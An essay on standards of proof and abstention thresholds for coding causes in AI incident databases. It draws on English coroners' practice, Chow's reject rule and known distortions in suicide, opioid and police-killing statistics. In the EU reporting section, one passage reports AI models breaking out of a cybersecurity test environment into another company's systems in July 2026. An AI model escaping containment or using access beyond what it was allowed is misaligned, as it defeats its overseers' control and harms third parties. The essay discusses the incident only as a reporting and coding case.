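Coroners in England and Wales return an open conclusion in roughly the cases where an American certifier would enter "undetermined". For a long time everyone at an inquest assumed that a finding of suicide needed the criminal standard of proof, under which the coroner or jury must be sure. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Maughan* (2020), people often saw this standard as letting coroners return an open conclusion when they had no positive and direct evidence.

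The assumption was challenged in *R on the application of Maughan v HM Senior Coroner for Oxfordshire* (2021), a case about the death of James Maughan, who had a history of mental health problems and had threatened self-harm the evening before. Following official guidance, the coroner decided that the jury could not safely be sure of suicide, so it could not give suicide as its short conclusion. The coroner still let the jury write a narrative of the circumstances on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it could include what it found more likely than not. The inquest therefore used two standards of proof, and the jury could describe a suicide in its narrative that it could not give as its conclusion.

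The family's challenge to this went through the High Court in July 2018 and the Court of Appeal in May 2019. In a summary of its November 2020 judgment, the UK Supreme Court said the question was what "degree of conclusivity" an inquest needs, and whether it is the same for both kinds of conclusion. The justices chose the balance of probabilities by three to two, with Lady Arden leading the majority and Lord Kerr and Lord Reed dissenting (Jones 2020, *Case Comment*). The ruling covers unlawful killing as well as suicide. It moved England from near the top of the American scale to just above the middle.

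The reasons for choosing a standard of proof are more useful to an incident database than the standard chosen. Browne Jacobson's *Supreme Court confirms the standard of proof for suicide AND unlawful killing* (2020) quotes the court's warning that, under the criminal standard, coroners might record too few suicides and miss lessons from those deaths. The American guide puts more weight on the harm of wrongly calling a death a suicide. The right standard depends on how these two harms compare.

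Lowering the standard of proof moves some deaths from open to suicide even if no more people kill themselves. Anyone comparing English figures from before and after the change should therefore look at suicides and open conclusions together. If suicides rise and open conclusions fall by about as much, coroners have probably recorded the same kinds of deaths differently. It is also unclear which year the figures should shift, because coroners may have changed their practice after the first ruling or waited for the last. AI incident databases can spare readers this uncertainty by publishing the date of any change in their standard and storing with each record the standard the coder used.

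### Working out the bar from the costs

Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) gives the best rule for when a pattern-recognition machine should refuse to classify an unclear input, and describes how errors fall as refusals rise. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* states the rule in terms of losses. A coder can apply this version directly by abstaining when the expected loss from answering is greater than the loss from abstaining.

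Suppose a correct code costs nothing, a wrong code costs 1, and "undetermined" costs r, whatever the truth turns out to be. If a coder assigns a code that has probability p, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is 1 − p. If the coder enters "undetermined", the loss is r. The code is therefore the better choice when 1 − p is no greater than r, or:

p ≥ 1 − r

Only the most probable code needs checking, because every other code has a larger expected loss.

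If r is 0.3, an open entry does 0.3 times as much damage as a wrong one, and a coder should assign a cause only if its probability is at least 0.7. Suppose an outage has three possible causes: an AI tool's command (0.45), a misconfigured permission (0.35) and a hardware fault (0.20). Blaming the tool has an expected loss of 0.55, compared with 0.30 for "undetermined", so the coder enters "undetermined".

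Suppose a patient received an overdose at a clinic that used an AI dosing tool. Either the tool miscalculated the dose (probability 0.75) or a nurse typed the wrong weight (0.25). Blaming the tool has an expected loss of 0.25, which is less than the 0.30 loss for "undetermined", so the coder assigns the code. But if the record will name the tool's maker, and the database's editors set the loss for a wrong code there at 2, the expected loss doubles to 0.50 and the coder records "undetermined" on the same evidence. If a wrong code has loss c and "undetermined" has loss r, the probability needed to assign a cause is 1 − r/c, which in this case is 0.85.

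A hypothetical batch of ten incidents illustrates Chow's tradeoff. Their leading codes have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45, and the penalty is 1 for a wrong code and 0.3 for "undetermined".

| Bar | Incidents coded | Expected wrong codes | Undetermined | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 2.60 | 1 | 2.90 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 0.90 | 5 | 2.40 |
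| 0.9 | 2 | 0.15 | 8 | 2.55 |

The bar of 0.9 gives the fewest errors, and the bar of 0.5 leaves the fewest gaps. The total is lowest at 0.7, as the formula predicts, but only slightly higher at 0.9, so a database that sets its bar somewhat too high loses little in this example. I would not rely much on that result, because the difference depends on the mix of cases.

The formula can also be used in reverse. Setting a bar of 50% means treating a wrong code as twice as bad as an open one. At 70% it is about 3.3 times as bad, and at 90% ten times. Editors who find it hard to choose a bar directly may find it easier to decide how much worse a wrong code is than an open one.

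Some recommendations in the American guide that look inconsistent make more sense in these terms. Sudden infant death syndrome is the label for infant deaths that stay unexplained after a complete investigation. Hanzlick and colleagues accept that considerable evidence points to natural causes in these cases, yet they recommend "undetermined" for the manner, partly because the choice does not change the death's statistical code. For the statistics, then, "undetermined" does almost no harm, so r is close to zero and the required confidence is close to certainty. One reviewer agreed in principle but entered "natural" anyway because it is traditionally thought less likely to hurt the family, a harm that the statistics leave out.

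The formula gives less support to the guide's advice on weak suicide cases. Suppose a death is 60% likely to be a suicide and 40% likely to be an accident. Suicide misses the 70% bar, and the guide allows the certifier to enter "accident" or "undetermined". But "accident" is probably wrong, so entering it makes sense only if a false "accident" does little harm. The Supreme Court's worry about lessons not being learnt is a reason to doubt that. If a false "accident" does as much harm as a false "suicide", entering "accident" has an expected loss of 0.60, twice that of "undetermined". Coders of AI incidents can make the same mistake when they fall back on "human error" because the case against the software is too weak.

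Editors may also assign different penalties to the two kinds of error. Suppose the penalty is 2 for wrongly recording that an AI system contributed and 1 for wrongly recording that it did not, and r stays at 0.3. The coder then enters "contributed" if the probability that the system contributed is at least 0.85, "did not contribute" if it is at most 0.30, and "undetermined" otherwise. If regulators rely on the database to catch dangerous systems, the editors might well want to reverse the two penalties.

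### Ahead of its rivals, or above a fixed bar

A coder can follow a relative rule and enter whichever cause code has the most support, or an absolute rule and enter a code only if its support reaches a fixed threshold. If two codes have support of 0.55 and 0.45, a coder using the relative rule enters the first, while a coder using an absolute threshold of 0.7 enters "undetermined".

The relative rule is attractive because coders can follow it without estimating any numbers and nearly always reach an answer. It is also the right rule for someone who has to act on the most likely cause anyway, such as an engineer deciding which log to request first. With two options, it is equivalent to setting r at 0.5 or higher, where abstaining is never better than choosing the more likely cause.

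Assigning the more probable cause is a weak rule for a permanent record. If a database holds 100 incidents, each with a 0.55 probability of one cause and a 0.45 probability of the same alternative, and those probabilities are sound, about 45 of the codes will be wrong. All 100 records will show the same cause, so readers won't be able to tell from them that the true split is nearly even.

The relative rule also makes the answer depend on how finely the designers divided the list of options. Suppose the two options for an outage are "human error", with a probability of 0.55, and "AI tool", with 0.45. The coder enters "human error". A later edition of the taxonomy splits human error into "misconfigured permissions" (0.30) and "skipped review" (0.25). "AI tool" is now the most probable option, so a coder who applies the same rule to the same evidence enters that instead. The coder who requires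 a probability of at least 0.7 enters "undetermined" under both editions.

An absolute rule also works poorly with a finely divided list of causes, since every split lowers the probability of the leading code and sends more cases into "undetermined". The two-level taxonomy suggested earlier for technical causes solves this by letting coders add the probabilities of related causes. If the misconfigured permissions have a probability of 0.45, the skipped review 0.40 and the AI tool 0.15, neither human error meets the threshold alone, but the broader category "human error" does, at 0.85.

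Death investigators have run into the same problem. When the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published comments on a draft definition of "undetermined", one commenter asked what a certifier should do after ruling out some manners of death but not all. For example, a death might clearly have had no medical cause but be undetermined between accident and homicide. Recording only "undetermined" loses that information. In an AI incident record, the coder can keep it by listing which candidate causes remain and which the evidence excludes. The same commenter wanted investigators to weigh "relevant" information instead of "available" information. That change makes sense for coders too, since ten copies of one wire story are all available but add no more evidence than one.

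### Coders do not have real probabilities

A coder who gives a cause a probability of 0.75 has usually not calculated it, because nobody has a count of past overdoses at clinics with dosing tools, sorted by true cause. A formula that uses such numbers can look more scientific than it is.

The coder only has to judge which side of the bar the case falls on, so a rough estimate is enough. One way to decide is to imagine ten incidents with evidence of the same quality and ask whether more than three of the codes would turn out wrong. If the coder cannot tell, the case is near the bar, and assigning a cause and recording "undetermined" are about equally good choices.

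Coders can also grade evidence by kind, without using numbers. A reviewer of the American guide passed on one such scheme for judging cause of death, from the medical examiner Charles Hirsch. The strongest class is findings incompatible with life, such as a ruptured heart. Next come findings that could explain the death, then marginal findings with a compelling history, then deaths, such as those from epilepsy, where the autopsy shows nothing but the history is positive and the examiner has excluded other causes. The last class is undetermined. An AI version might start with a log that shows the tool issuing the fatal command, followed by a credible inside account that fits the timing, and then by only a known weakness of the product. Editors would have to decide once which grades are enough to assign a cause, and coders would then only have to recognise the grade.

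Badly calibrated coders are a more serious problem. A coder who reports 0.8 confidence but is right only 60 times in 100 has an expected loss of 0.4 on each code, and would have done better to leave those cases open. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* reports that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff between errors and refusals when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Its evidence is a test on remote-sensing images, which are very different from incident reports, but the idea still applies. If coders prove overconfident about software malfunctions but well calibrated about scams, the editors can raise the threshold for malfunctions alone.

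To check their codes, editors need cases where the truth came out later, perhaps through a lawsuit or a regulator's investigation. Death certifiers still lack such a check after more than a century. The National Academies' report on death investigation found that accuracy rates for manner of death "are currently unknown", in a passage that Law360's *Justice Requires Excluding Manner Of Death As Evidence* quotes. So nobody can say whether certificates issued at the 70% bar are right 70% of the time. Until AI databases have checked their own codes, their thresholds will be instructions on how careful to be, not measured error rates.

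Coders also go wrong when they judge one explanation without comparing it with its rivals. Hanzlick and colleagues recommend "undetermined" for a second unexplained infant death in the same family, because two such deaths are unlikely to happen by chance. They rightly do not recommend "homicide", because it is also rare for a parent to kill two infants, and the low odds of one explanation are not enough to establish another. Similarly, engineers hardly ever delete a live environment by hand, but AI tools hardly ever do it either, so a coder has to compare the two before naming the tool as the cause.

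When a coder doubts that a cause is probable enough to assign, the best response is often to look for one more document. The National Academies' *Strengthening the U.S. Medicolegal Death Investigation System* (2025) describes a 24-year-old man who died in a tribal prison in Montana. Deland Weyrauch, the deputy medical examiner, found no injury that explained the death. He traced it to a breakdown of muscle tissue, which can stop the heart. Both antipsychotic drugs and restraint can cause this breakdown, so he obtained the prison's video, which showed the man sitting calmly in a restraint chair. Weyrauch still could not tell whether the man had meant to die. He then read the ambulance report from an emergency visit before the imprisonment, which recorded that the man had told staff he had taken all four bottles of his medication and that it was his "first attempt of suicide". Weyrauch certified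 the death as a suicide.

The cost model limits how much effort such a search deserves. A document that is certain to settle the question saves the coder the loss that would otherwise remain, which is 0.30 for "undetermined" when the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, and 0.25 for a possible error when they are 0.75 and 0.25. If the effort of finding the document would exceed that loss, the coder should stop. Weyrauch estimated that only about one in 20 to 30 cases needs comparable work.

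### Whose costs count

No single threshold suits everyone who uses incident records, because a wrong code harms some users more than others. An engineer listing possible failures to test for may waste an afternoon on one that never happened. An insurer setting a premium may lose money, and a company wrongly recorded as responsible for an injury may lose customers. For the overdose at 0.75, the engineer would want the code and the company would want "undetermined".

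Databases can largely meet the needs of users who require different levels of certainty by storing how sure the coder was as well as the code. If each record gives the leading answer and a confidence band (below 50%, 50 to 70%, 70 to 90%, above 90%), an engineer can include everything above 50% and an insurer can start at 90%. The GMF labels "known" and "potential" already do this with two bands. But people will copy the leading answer and drop the band, so the main field, which feeds charts and headlines, should still name a cause only when the coder's confidence meets the database's published threshold.

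Maughan's inquest shows why the database has to label the two levels clearly. The narrative was based on one standard of proof and the short conclusion on another, so readers could draw opposite conclusions depending on which part they read.

Editors should also decide in advance how serious each kind of error is for each field. If coders decide this case by case, they will be tempted to consider their own comfort. Hanzlick and colleagues warn certifiers not to classify a death with a view to helping a prosecution or avoiding difficult publicity. Yet when they suggest "homicide" for deaths under police restraint, one of their arguments is that it makes the public less likely to suspect a cover-up. This may be a good reason, but it concerns the office's reputation, not how the person died. The equivalent in AI incident records would be to require more certainty when a company threatens to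 sue or, just as bad, less when everyone dislikes the company.

### Reporting an incident and recording its cause

A company should need much less certainty to report an incident to a regulator than a coder needs to record its cause. A needless report takes some staff time, and the regulator can close the file, while a missed report may leave a dangerous system running. If missing a report is nine times as bad as filing a needless one, a company should report whenever the chance that its system was responsible exceeds 10%. A 10% chance is far too low for a coder to record the system as the cause.

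Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident (*Article 73*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). If someone has died, suspicion of a link is enough and the limit is 10 days. The limit is two days for widespread infringements of EU law and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and a complete one later.

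After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. It may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has told the authorities. Early reporting therefore helps preserve the evidence a coder will need to assign a cause.

The EU AI Act does not put a number on "reasonable likelihood." In its draft guidelines of September 2025, the European Commission (2025) wrote that the incident or malfunction must be "causal, or likely to be causal" for the harm. Many readers would take "likely" to mean more than 50%, which is a high bar for an early warning. A provider that put the chance at 40% could argue that it had nothing to report. The 15-day limit may not close this gap, because it runs from awareness of a serious incident, which the Act defines as one that directly or indirectly leads to the harm.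 A provider that honestly cannot tell whether its system led to the harm could argue that the 15 days have not started. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* (2025) noted that the Commission planned a final version after its consultation. A percentage or a few borderline examples in that version would help.

The EU has since postponed its rules on high-risk systems, which gives providers time to prepare. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering three sections of the Act's Chapter III. The reporting duty in Article 73 is in a different chapter, but the delayed sections include the rules that define a high-risk system. Until those rules apply,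 the duty will probably cover few systems.

Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents under Article 55 of the EU AI Act. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, in the Commission's view, filing such a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. In July 2026, during in-house tests of their cybersecurity skills, OpenAI's models broke out of the test environment and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the public and to the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. A coder can use OpenAI's disclosure to establish that AI was involved and whose models they were, but should use the investigations to determine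 why the containment failed.

An Article 73 report is good evidence that the provider thought a link between its system and the incident was reasonably likely or, if somebody died, that it suspected one. When a database receives such a report from a regulator, the coder should therefore enter "pending" for whether the system contributed and wait for the complete report. If the coder enters "contributed" based on the first notice, the providers that report most readily will appear to have the most dangerous systems.

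### Coding one case

A coder can work through the overdose at the clinic, or any other single question about a single incident, in this order.

1. Write down the question and every answer that the evidence leaves open, with "something else" as one of them. For the clinic, the answers are a miscalculation by the tool, a wrong weight typed by the nurse, and anything nobody has thought of. Earlier, the third had no share of the probability. It should usually have a small one.
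2. Check whether "not reported" or "pending" fits better. If the sources never discuss the cause, or the hospital regulator is still investigating, there is nothing to weigh yet.
3. Name the document that would settle the question and get it if the effort is reasonable. Here it would be the tool's log of the weight it received.
4. Put the leading answer in a band before looking up the bar, so that the bar does not influence the estimate.
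5. Compare the band with the published bar for that field. If the band straddles the bar, decide which side the case is on by imagining ten similar incidents.
6. If the answer falls short, try a broader one. "An error in calculating or entering the dose" may clear the bar when neither half of it does.
7. If nothing useful clears the bar, enter "undetermined" and note the surviving candidates, the ones the evidence rules out and the missing document.

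Suppose that after the first step the coder puts the probability that the miscalculation was the cause at 0.72, the nurse's error at 0.23 and everything else at 0.05. In a field that requires a probability of at least 0.70, the coder records the miscalculation as the cause. In a field that names the tool's maker as responsible and requires at least 0.85, the coder enters "undetermined" and notes that the tool's log would settle the question.

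## What forced and default codes did to death statistics

A threshold is applied to one record at a time, but most people see incident data as totals, and a rule that codes each record sensibly can still produce a badly wrong total. Suppose a database holds 100 incidents, and in each one the evidence makes misuse by a person 60% likely and a system failure 40% likely. A coder who always enters the more likely code will record 100 cases of misuse and no system failures. Someone who reads only the totals will conclude that these systems never fail, when the best estimate is about 60 cases of misuse and 40 system failures.

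Guessing the more likely cause is still the best way to get individual records right. About 60 of the 100 codes will be correct, and no other rule does better on this evidence. If the coder instead chose at random, entering "misuse" with a probability of 0.6 and "system failure" with a probability of 0.4, the totals would be close to 60 and 40, but only about 52 records would be correct (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). With a single substantive code per record, the coder has to choose between getting the most records right and getting accurate totals.

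Real collections also contain easy cases, which make the error smaller. Suppose misuse is 90% likely in 50 of the incidents, 60% likely in 30 and 20% likely in the other 20. Coding each incident by its more likely cause gives 80 cases of misuse and 20 system failures, while the expected numbers are 67 and 33. About 17 system failures are coded as misuse and about four cases of misuse are coded as system failures, so the misuse total is about 13 too high. The total is right only if the errors in the two directions cancel.

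Recording best guesses can also exaggerate a trend. Suppose each of this year's 100 incidents is 60% likely to be misuse, and each of next year's 100 is 45% likely. The expected number of misuse cases falls from 60 to 45, but the recorded number falls from 100 to zero.

Wrong codes can enter a database without anyone weighing the evidence. Under a default rule, coders enter one particular code whenever the source doesn't give the information, however unlikely that code is. Omissions distort totals when someone leaves a detail out of a record and the people counting treat the missing detail as a "no". The largest studies of death statistics concern these two problems, so they are only indirect evidence about forced choice, where the form has no way to record that the answer is unknown. The examiner who felt compelled to "write something" about Alex's death probably faced a forced choice, but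 one family's account can't show how much forced choice distorts a national count.

### Narrative verdicts in England and Wales

Coroners in England and Wales hold around 30,000 inquests a year into unnatural or unexpected deaths. They traditionally ended an inquest with a short verdict such as accident, suicide or open, but they can instead give a narrative verdict, a few sentences about how the person died. *Coroners' verdicts and suicide statistics in England and Wales* (Gunnell, Hawton and Kapur, 2011) reports that narrative verdicts rose from 111 in 2001 to 3,012 in 2009, when they made up more than a tenth of all inquest verdicts.

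Coroners had good reasons to write narrative verdicts, which let them raise matters of public concern, such as a hospital's failings before a patient's death. In 2004 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled on the case of a man who had hanged himself in his prison cell. It held that such an inquest must normally end with the jury's conclusions on the disputed facts. The ruling probably encouraged coroners to write narratives, although the rise in their number had begun three years earlier. Some coroners also began to use them in difficult cases where they might once have returned an open verdict.

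Specialists at the Office for National Statistics (ONS) then read each narrative and gave the death a code from the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. According to ONS's *Suicide rates in the UK QMI* (2025), coders must treat a death from injury or poisoning as an accident if the certifier gives no indication of intent.

Gunnell and colleagues discuss a narrative about an inmate whom staff found hanging in his cell at a young offenders' institution. The jury concluded that he died from hanging, and criticised the institution for not telling his parents each time he had harmed himself. Nobody wrote that he had meant to die, so the coders recorded his death as an accident. Another coroner wrote that someone "took his own life with an accidental overdose", which coders might also have to count as an accident.

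By contrast, the ONS codes a death with an open verdict as one of undetermined intent and, if the person was at least 15, includes it in the suicide statistics, on the assumption that most such deaths are suicides. So an undecided coroner added a death to the suicide total by returning an open verdict, but to the accident total by writing a narrative that didn't mention intent. As coroners changed how they wrote up doubtful deaths, some of those deaths moved out of the suicide figures even though nobody had learned anything new about them.

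The ONS estimated that if every death by hanging or poisoning with a narrative verdict and an accident code was really a suicide, the 2009 suicide rate was 6% too low. Gunnell and colleagues point out that this is almost a third of the 20% reduction that the national suicide prevention strategy was meant to achieve, so an evaluation could have credited the strategy with a fall that came partly from the coding. Not all of those deaths can have been suicides, so 6% is too high for hanging and poisoning alone. But the estimate leaves out other common methods, such as drowning and jumping, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

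The ONS told BBC News' *Official data 'masking suicides'* that it was confident in the falling trend but was reviewing its methods. Its researchers had found no statistically significant effect on the published rates. They had also checked the coding and found that coders applied the rules uniformly. Uniform coding does not show that the rule was sound, because coders who apply a bad default uniformly make the same mistake every time.

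Louis Appleby, who chaired the government's advisory group on suicide prevention, made a better argument in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to BMJ editorial on Coroners’ verdicts and suicide statistics*. He said official statistics had always missed some probable suicides. Coroners used to record many of them as accidents and now might write a narrative instead, so he saw no reason to doubt that suicide had fallen. If he was right, the missing deaths had only moved from one wrong category to another.

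*Time trends in coroners' use of different verdicts for possible suicides* (Gunnell, Bennewith and colleagues, 2012) provides a partial test. The study covers possible suicides that 12 English coroners assessed in 1990/91, 1998 and 2005. Three experienced suicide researchers read the cases with open, accident or narrative verdicts and judged how likely each was to be a suicide. The table shows the coroners' verdicts on the deaths that counted as suicides in the study.

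| Coroner's verdict | 1990/91 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 72.0% | 65.4% |
| Open | 23.4% | 21.3% |
| Accident or misadventure | 4.6% | 9.1% |
| Narrative | 0% | 4.2% |

Official statistics were based on the first two rows, which covered 95.4% of these deaths in 1990/91 and 86.7% in 2005. If the real number of suicides had not changed, the official number in these districts would still have fallen by about 9%. Appleby was right that accident verdicts mattered at least as much as narratives, because they account for slightly more than half of the loss. But his argument depended on accident verdicts making up a constant share of these deaths, and that share doubled.

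The three researchers used looser criteria than the courts, which then required proof beyond reasonable doubt, so the gap between them and the coroners in any one year isn't purely error. The change between years is harder to explain by the difference in criteria.

Narrative verdicts distorted the figures through a default rule that applied when the coroner left out the person's intent. Coroners were not forced to return these verdicts, since every coroner could have returned an open verdict instead. Some coroners may have returned accident verdicts for a different reason, believing they were sparing the family.

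Local suicide figures were affected more than national ones. According to a University of Bristol summary of the wider research programme, coroners who gave more narrative verdicts gave fewer suicide verdicts, which made it hard to compare suicide rates between small areas. A health official could have mistaken a coroner's switch to narrative verdicts for a local fall in suicide.

In 2011 the ONS gave its coders better guidance and advised coroners to make clear, in cases of possible self-harm, what the person had intended, but the default rule remains. ONS (2025) compared 2013–2017 with 2019–2023 and found that the average number of accidental hangings and poisonings with a hard-to-code narrative had risen by 14%. The ONS had expected a fall, because coroners have needed less evidence to find suicide since the Maughan ruling. Part of the rise may reflect more drug deaths, since accidental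 poisonings as a whole rose by 47%.

American coders follow a default that can replace a certifier's "undetermined" with a specific condition. The death certificate has one part for the cause and another for contributing conditions. Some certifiers who cannot explain an infant's death enter "undetermined" as the cause and list a possible factor, such as mild inflammation of the airways, in the other part. *Death Certification and Surveillance* warns that coders will then record the listed condition as the cause of death. Listing a possible factor therefore produces a more misleading statistic than writing "undetermined" alone.

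### Overdoses with no named drug

Counts of opioid deaths in the United States were too low for years because many certifiers did not name the drug. The certifier describes the cause of an overdose death in words, and the National Center for Health Statistics turns the words into codes. One code records a drug poisoning and its intent, and others record the drugs. If the certifier writes just "drug overdose", the only drug code is the one for "other and unspecified drugs". The opioid total includes only certificates with an opioid code, so a heroin death certified this way appears in the overdose total but not the opioid total.

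About 20% of US overdose certificates named no drug, according to Slavova, Delcher and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Complexities in Quantifying Rates of Fatal Opioid-Related Overdose*. This was partly because some offices had a policy of not listing drugs and others did not run the tests. Only an estimated 75% of medical examiners and coroners always asked for toxicology on opioids other than heroin and fentanyl. States with a centralised medical examiner named drugs on 92% of overdose certificates on average, compared with 62% in states that relied on coroners.

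*Drug poisoning deaths in the United States, 1999–2012* reports that opioid painkillers appeared in 52.1% of 2012 overdose deaths in states that usually named drugs, but in 24.7% in states that often did not. A gap that large is hard to explain by differences in drug use alone, although drug use does vary by state, and in 1999 heroin was mentioned more often in the states with poorer records.

The Batten School's *Batten’s Ruhm* describes how Christopher Ruhm, an economist at the University of Virginia, estimated the deaths missing from the opioid and heroin counts. He used the death certificates that named at least one type of drug to estimate which drugs were involved in the others, then repeated the correction for each state. Nationally, the corrected death rates were 24% higher for opioids and 22% higher for heroin. In Pennsylvania, where certifiers had specified a drug category in only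 half of the fatal overdoses in 2014, the opioid rate rose from 8.5 to 17.8 deaths per 100,000 people.

The correction also changed the order of the states.

| State | Opioid rank, reported | Opioid rank, corrected | Heroin rank, reported | Heroin rank, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 32nd | 7th | 20th | 4th |
| Indiana | 36th | 15th | 29th | 19th |
| Louisiana | 40th | 21st | 31st | 20th |

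For opioids, 19 states moved by at least five places in the rankings. This matters because federal policies often target the states that seem to have the worst problems. Pennsylvania's opioid problem looked fairly ordinary in the reported figures.

Better record-keeping can look like a surge in deaths. South Carolina's published death rate from prescription opioids nearly doubled, from 4.7 per 100,000 in 2013 to 9.3 in 2014. Slavova and colleagues explain that the state's vital statistics office began collecting specific drug names in January 2014, and the share of poisoning certificates that named a specific drug rose from 57.7% to 94.4%. Dividing each year's rate by that year's share gives rough corrected rates of about 8.1 for 2013 and 9.9 for 2014, an increase of about a fifth.

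Nationally, Ruhm estimated in 2018 that about 39,999 drug deaths in 2015 involved opioids, compared with the official 33,091. His corrected counts were 20 to 35% higher than the reported ones in every year from 1999 to 2015. Slavova and colleagues also cite an estimate by Buchanich and colleagues that the records may have missed some 70,000 accidental opioid deaths over the same period. Both corrections assume that, after some adjustment, the deaths with no named drug resemble the deaths with one. Slavova and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable but hard to verify. It could fail if the offices that test least see a different mix of drugs.

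Nothing on the form forced this error. The data included a code for unspecified drugs, though many AI taxonomies have no such code. The opioid totals were wrong because the people who published them left out deaths with that code and rarely told readers how many there were. Even when a database records its unknowns faithfully, a published figure that omits them can mislead readers.

### Killings by police

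The international classification has a code for deaths from "legal intervention", which covers killings by police, but the American death certificate has no box for it. A certifier will usually give the manner as homicide, and coders can tell that police were involved only if the certifier mentions it in the text. *Death Certification and Surveillance* gives "Shot by other" as an acceptable description of how an injury occurred. If a certifier uses that description for someone shot by an officer, coders have no reason to record anything except an ordinary homicide.

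*Fatal police violence by race and state in the USA*, a 2021 Lancet paper from the Global Burden of Disease project, measured the effect by comparing national death records with three databases that journalists and volunteers had compiled, mostly from news reports and public records. It estimated that police violence killed about 30,800 people in the United States between 1980 and 2018, and that the official records missed about 17,100 of them, or 55.5%. The three databases cover only the later years, so the estimates for the 1980s and 1990s depend on the assumption that the official records missed deaths in much the same way then.

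Anyone who used the official figures to judge how serious police violence was, or whether a reform had reduced it, was working with fewer than half of the deaths. The rest were counted in total deaths, and usually as homicides, but not in the one category that would have prompted questions about policing.

When certifiers left out the police, coders classified the deaths as homicides by default. The choice was also partly forced, because the manner-of-death item has no option for a killing by police, though certifiers could always have added the fact in words. Some had a reason to leave it out, because in some counties the sheriff is also the coroner, so the office that describes the death may be the one whose deputy caused it.

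### When a guess is worth making

The ONS counts open verdicts as suicides in its total for England, a guess that makes the total much more accurate. In a 1990/91 sample, suicide verdicts alone covered 72.0% of the deaths that researchers judged to be suicides. Adding open verdicts raised this to 95.4%.

This guess is safer than a coder's best guess for two reasons. The ONS makes it when adding up the deaths and leaves each record coded as undetermined, so anyone who disagrees can take those deaths out again. The ONS also limits it to people aged 15 and over, because it is unclear whether the same assumption is appropriate for younger children. The share of suicides among such deaths in one country can't be assumed to hold in another. Reviewers in Sweden reclassified 70 to 75% of deaths of undetermined intent as suicides, while reviewers in a similar exercise in Israel judged only about 11%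 to be probable suicides.

Counting the two codes together also keeps the total steady when coroners move deaths between them. The share of official suicides coded as intentional self-harm rose from 81.2% in 2017 to around 89% from 2020. ONS thinks coroners were probably recording as suicide some deaths that they would once have left open. This had little effect on the total.

People working on prevention also can't always wait for a finding. In 2024 the median delay between a suicide and its registration was 199 days in England and 269 in Wales, because the coroner has to finish the inquest first. Figures that old can't show whether a new method of suicide is spreading now. Health agencies in both countries therefore publish separate counts of suspected suicides, well before the inquests end. These counts are guesses, but they are labeled as suspected, and a wrong guess never enters the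 death record.

A federal official deciding in 2017 where to send treatment funds would also have done better with Ruhm's estimate for Pennsylvania than with the reported figure. Ranking the state seventh would have done little harm if it really belonged in tenth place, but leaving it in 32nd place could have done much more.

Guesses do the most harm when people base them on what they expect to find and then treat the results as evidence. *Coronial Practice, Indigeneity and Suicide* describes this among Australian coroners, who seem much less reluctant to find suicide when the dead person is Indigenous. They expect a higher suicide rate among Indigenous Australians, and their verdicts then help to raise the recorded rate. The article argues that part of the gap may come from coroners' reluctance to find suicide among everyone else, though it does not deny that the true Indigenous rate is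 unacceptably high.

Occasionally researchers don't need to guess an unspecified cause of death, because the guess would not change their findings. *Smoking, education level and excess premature deaths in the USA* left deaths from unspecified drugs out of its opioid count, then counted all of them as opioid deaths, and its main results stayed the same.

### AI incident forms with a built-in answer

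A form that enters "user error" when nobody selects a cause would distort comparisons between AI companies, as the opioid figures did between states. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 incidents, and the system was at fault in 400 at each. Staff state a cause in 90% of reports at the first company and 50% at the second, regardless of what the cause was. If the software enters "user error" in the rest, the records will show 360 system failures at the first company and 200 at the second. The second looks much safer only because its staff stated a cause less often. If it later trains them to state a cause in every report, its recorded failures will double from 200 to 400, much as South Carolina's opioid deaths appeared to double.

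Incentives make this problem worse for AI incidents than for overdoses. Few certifiers had anything to gain from leaving a drug off a death certificate, but a company benefits if an empty field in an incident record counts in its favour. Its position is closer to that of a sheriff who is also the coroner and has a stake in how some deaths are classified.

A default of "misuse" is easier to overlook because coders can apply it even when no software fills it in. Suppose a chatbot gives someone instructions for making a dangerous substance and the person is hurt. The person typed the request, so a coder may automatically enter "misuse". But the chatbot's safeguards should have caught the request, and the articles may not explain why they didn't. If coders do this routinely, the database will hold many cases of misuse and hardly any of failed safeguards, and a developer could cite those counts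 as evidence that the safeguards work.

Language models are likely to apply such habits very consistently. If a model must pick the best option from a list without "undetermined", it will make a best guess in every unclear case, and thousands of codes may lean the same way. Testing whether the model gives the same answer each time would not reveal this, just as the ONS coders' consistency did not reveal the problem with the accident rule.

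The OECD's proposed reporting framework is closer to a pure forced choice than anything in the death statistics, because its mandatory lists have no "unknown" option. Submitters might pick the most likely cause, pick the least embarrassing one, or write a note under "other". The studies of death certificates can't show which they would do, because certifiers and coroners had more room to record doubt.

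Databases that do record doubt could have the same problem that the American rule about contributing conditions creates. If a coder enters "undetermined" and lists the remaining possible causes in a field that another program reads, the program may record the first one as the cause, just as American coders do with a listed illness. Listing them in free text or in a field clearly labelled "not established" would be safer.

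Nothing suggests that AI databases understate system failures by the same 6%, 21% or 55%, and some may overstate them. If journalists mostly cover incidents where a machine seems to be to blame, a coder who guesses from their articles will record too many failures.

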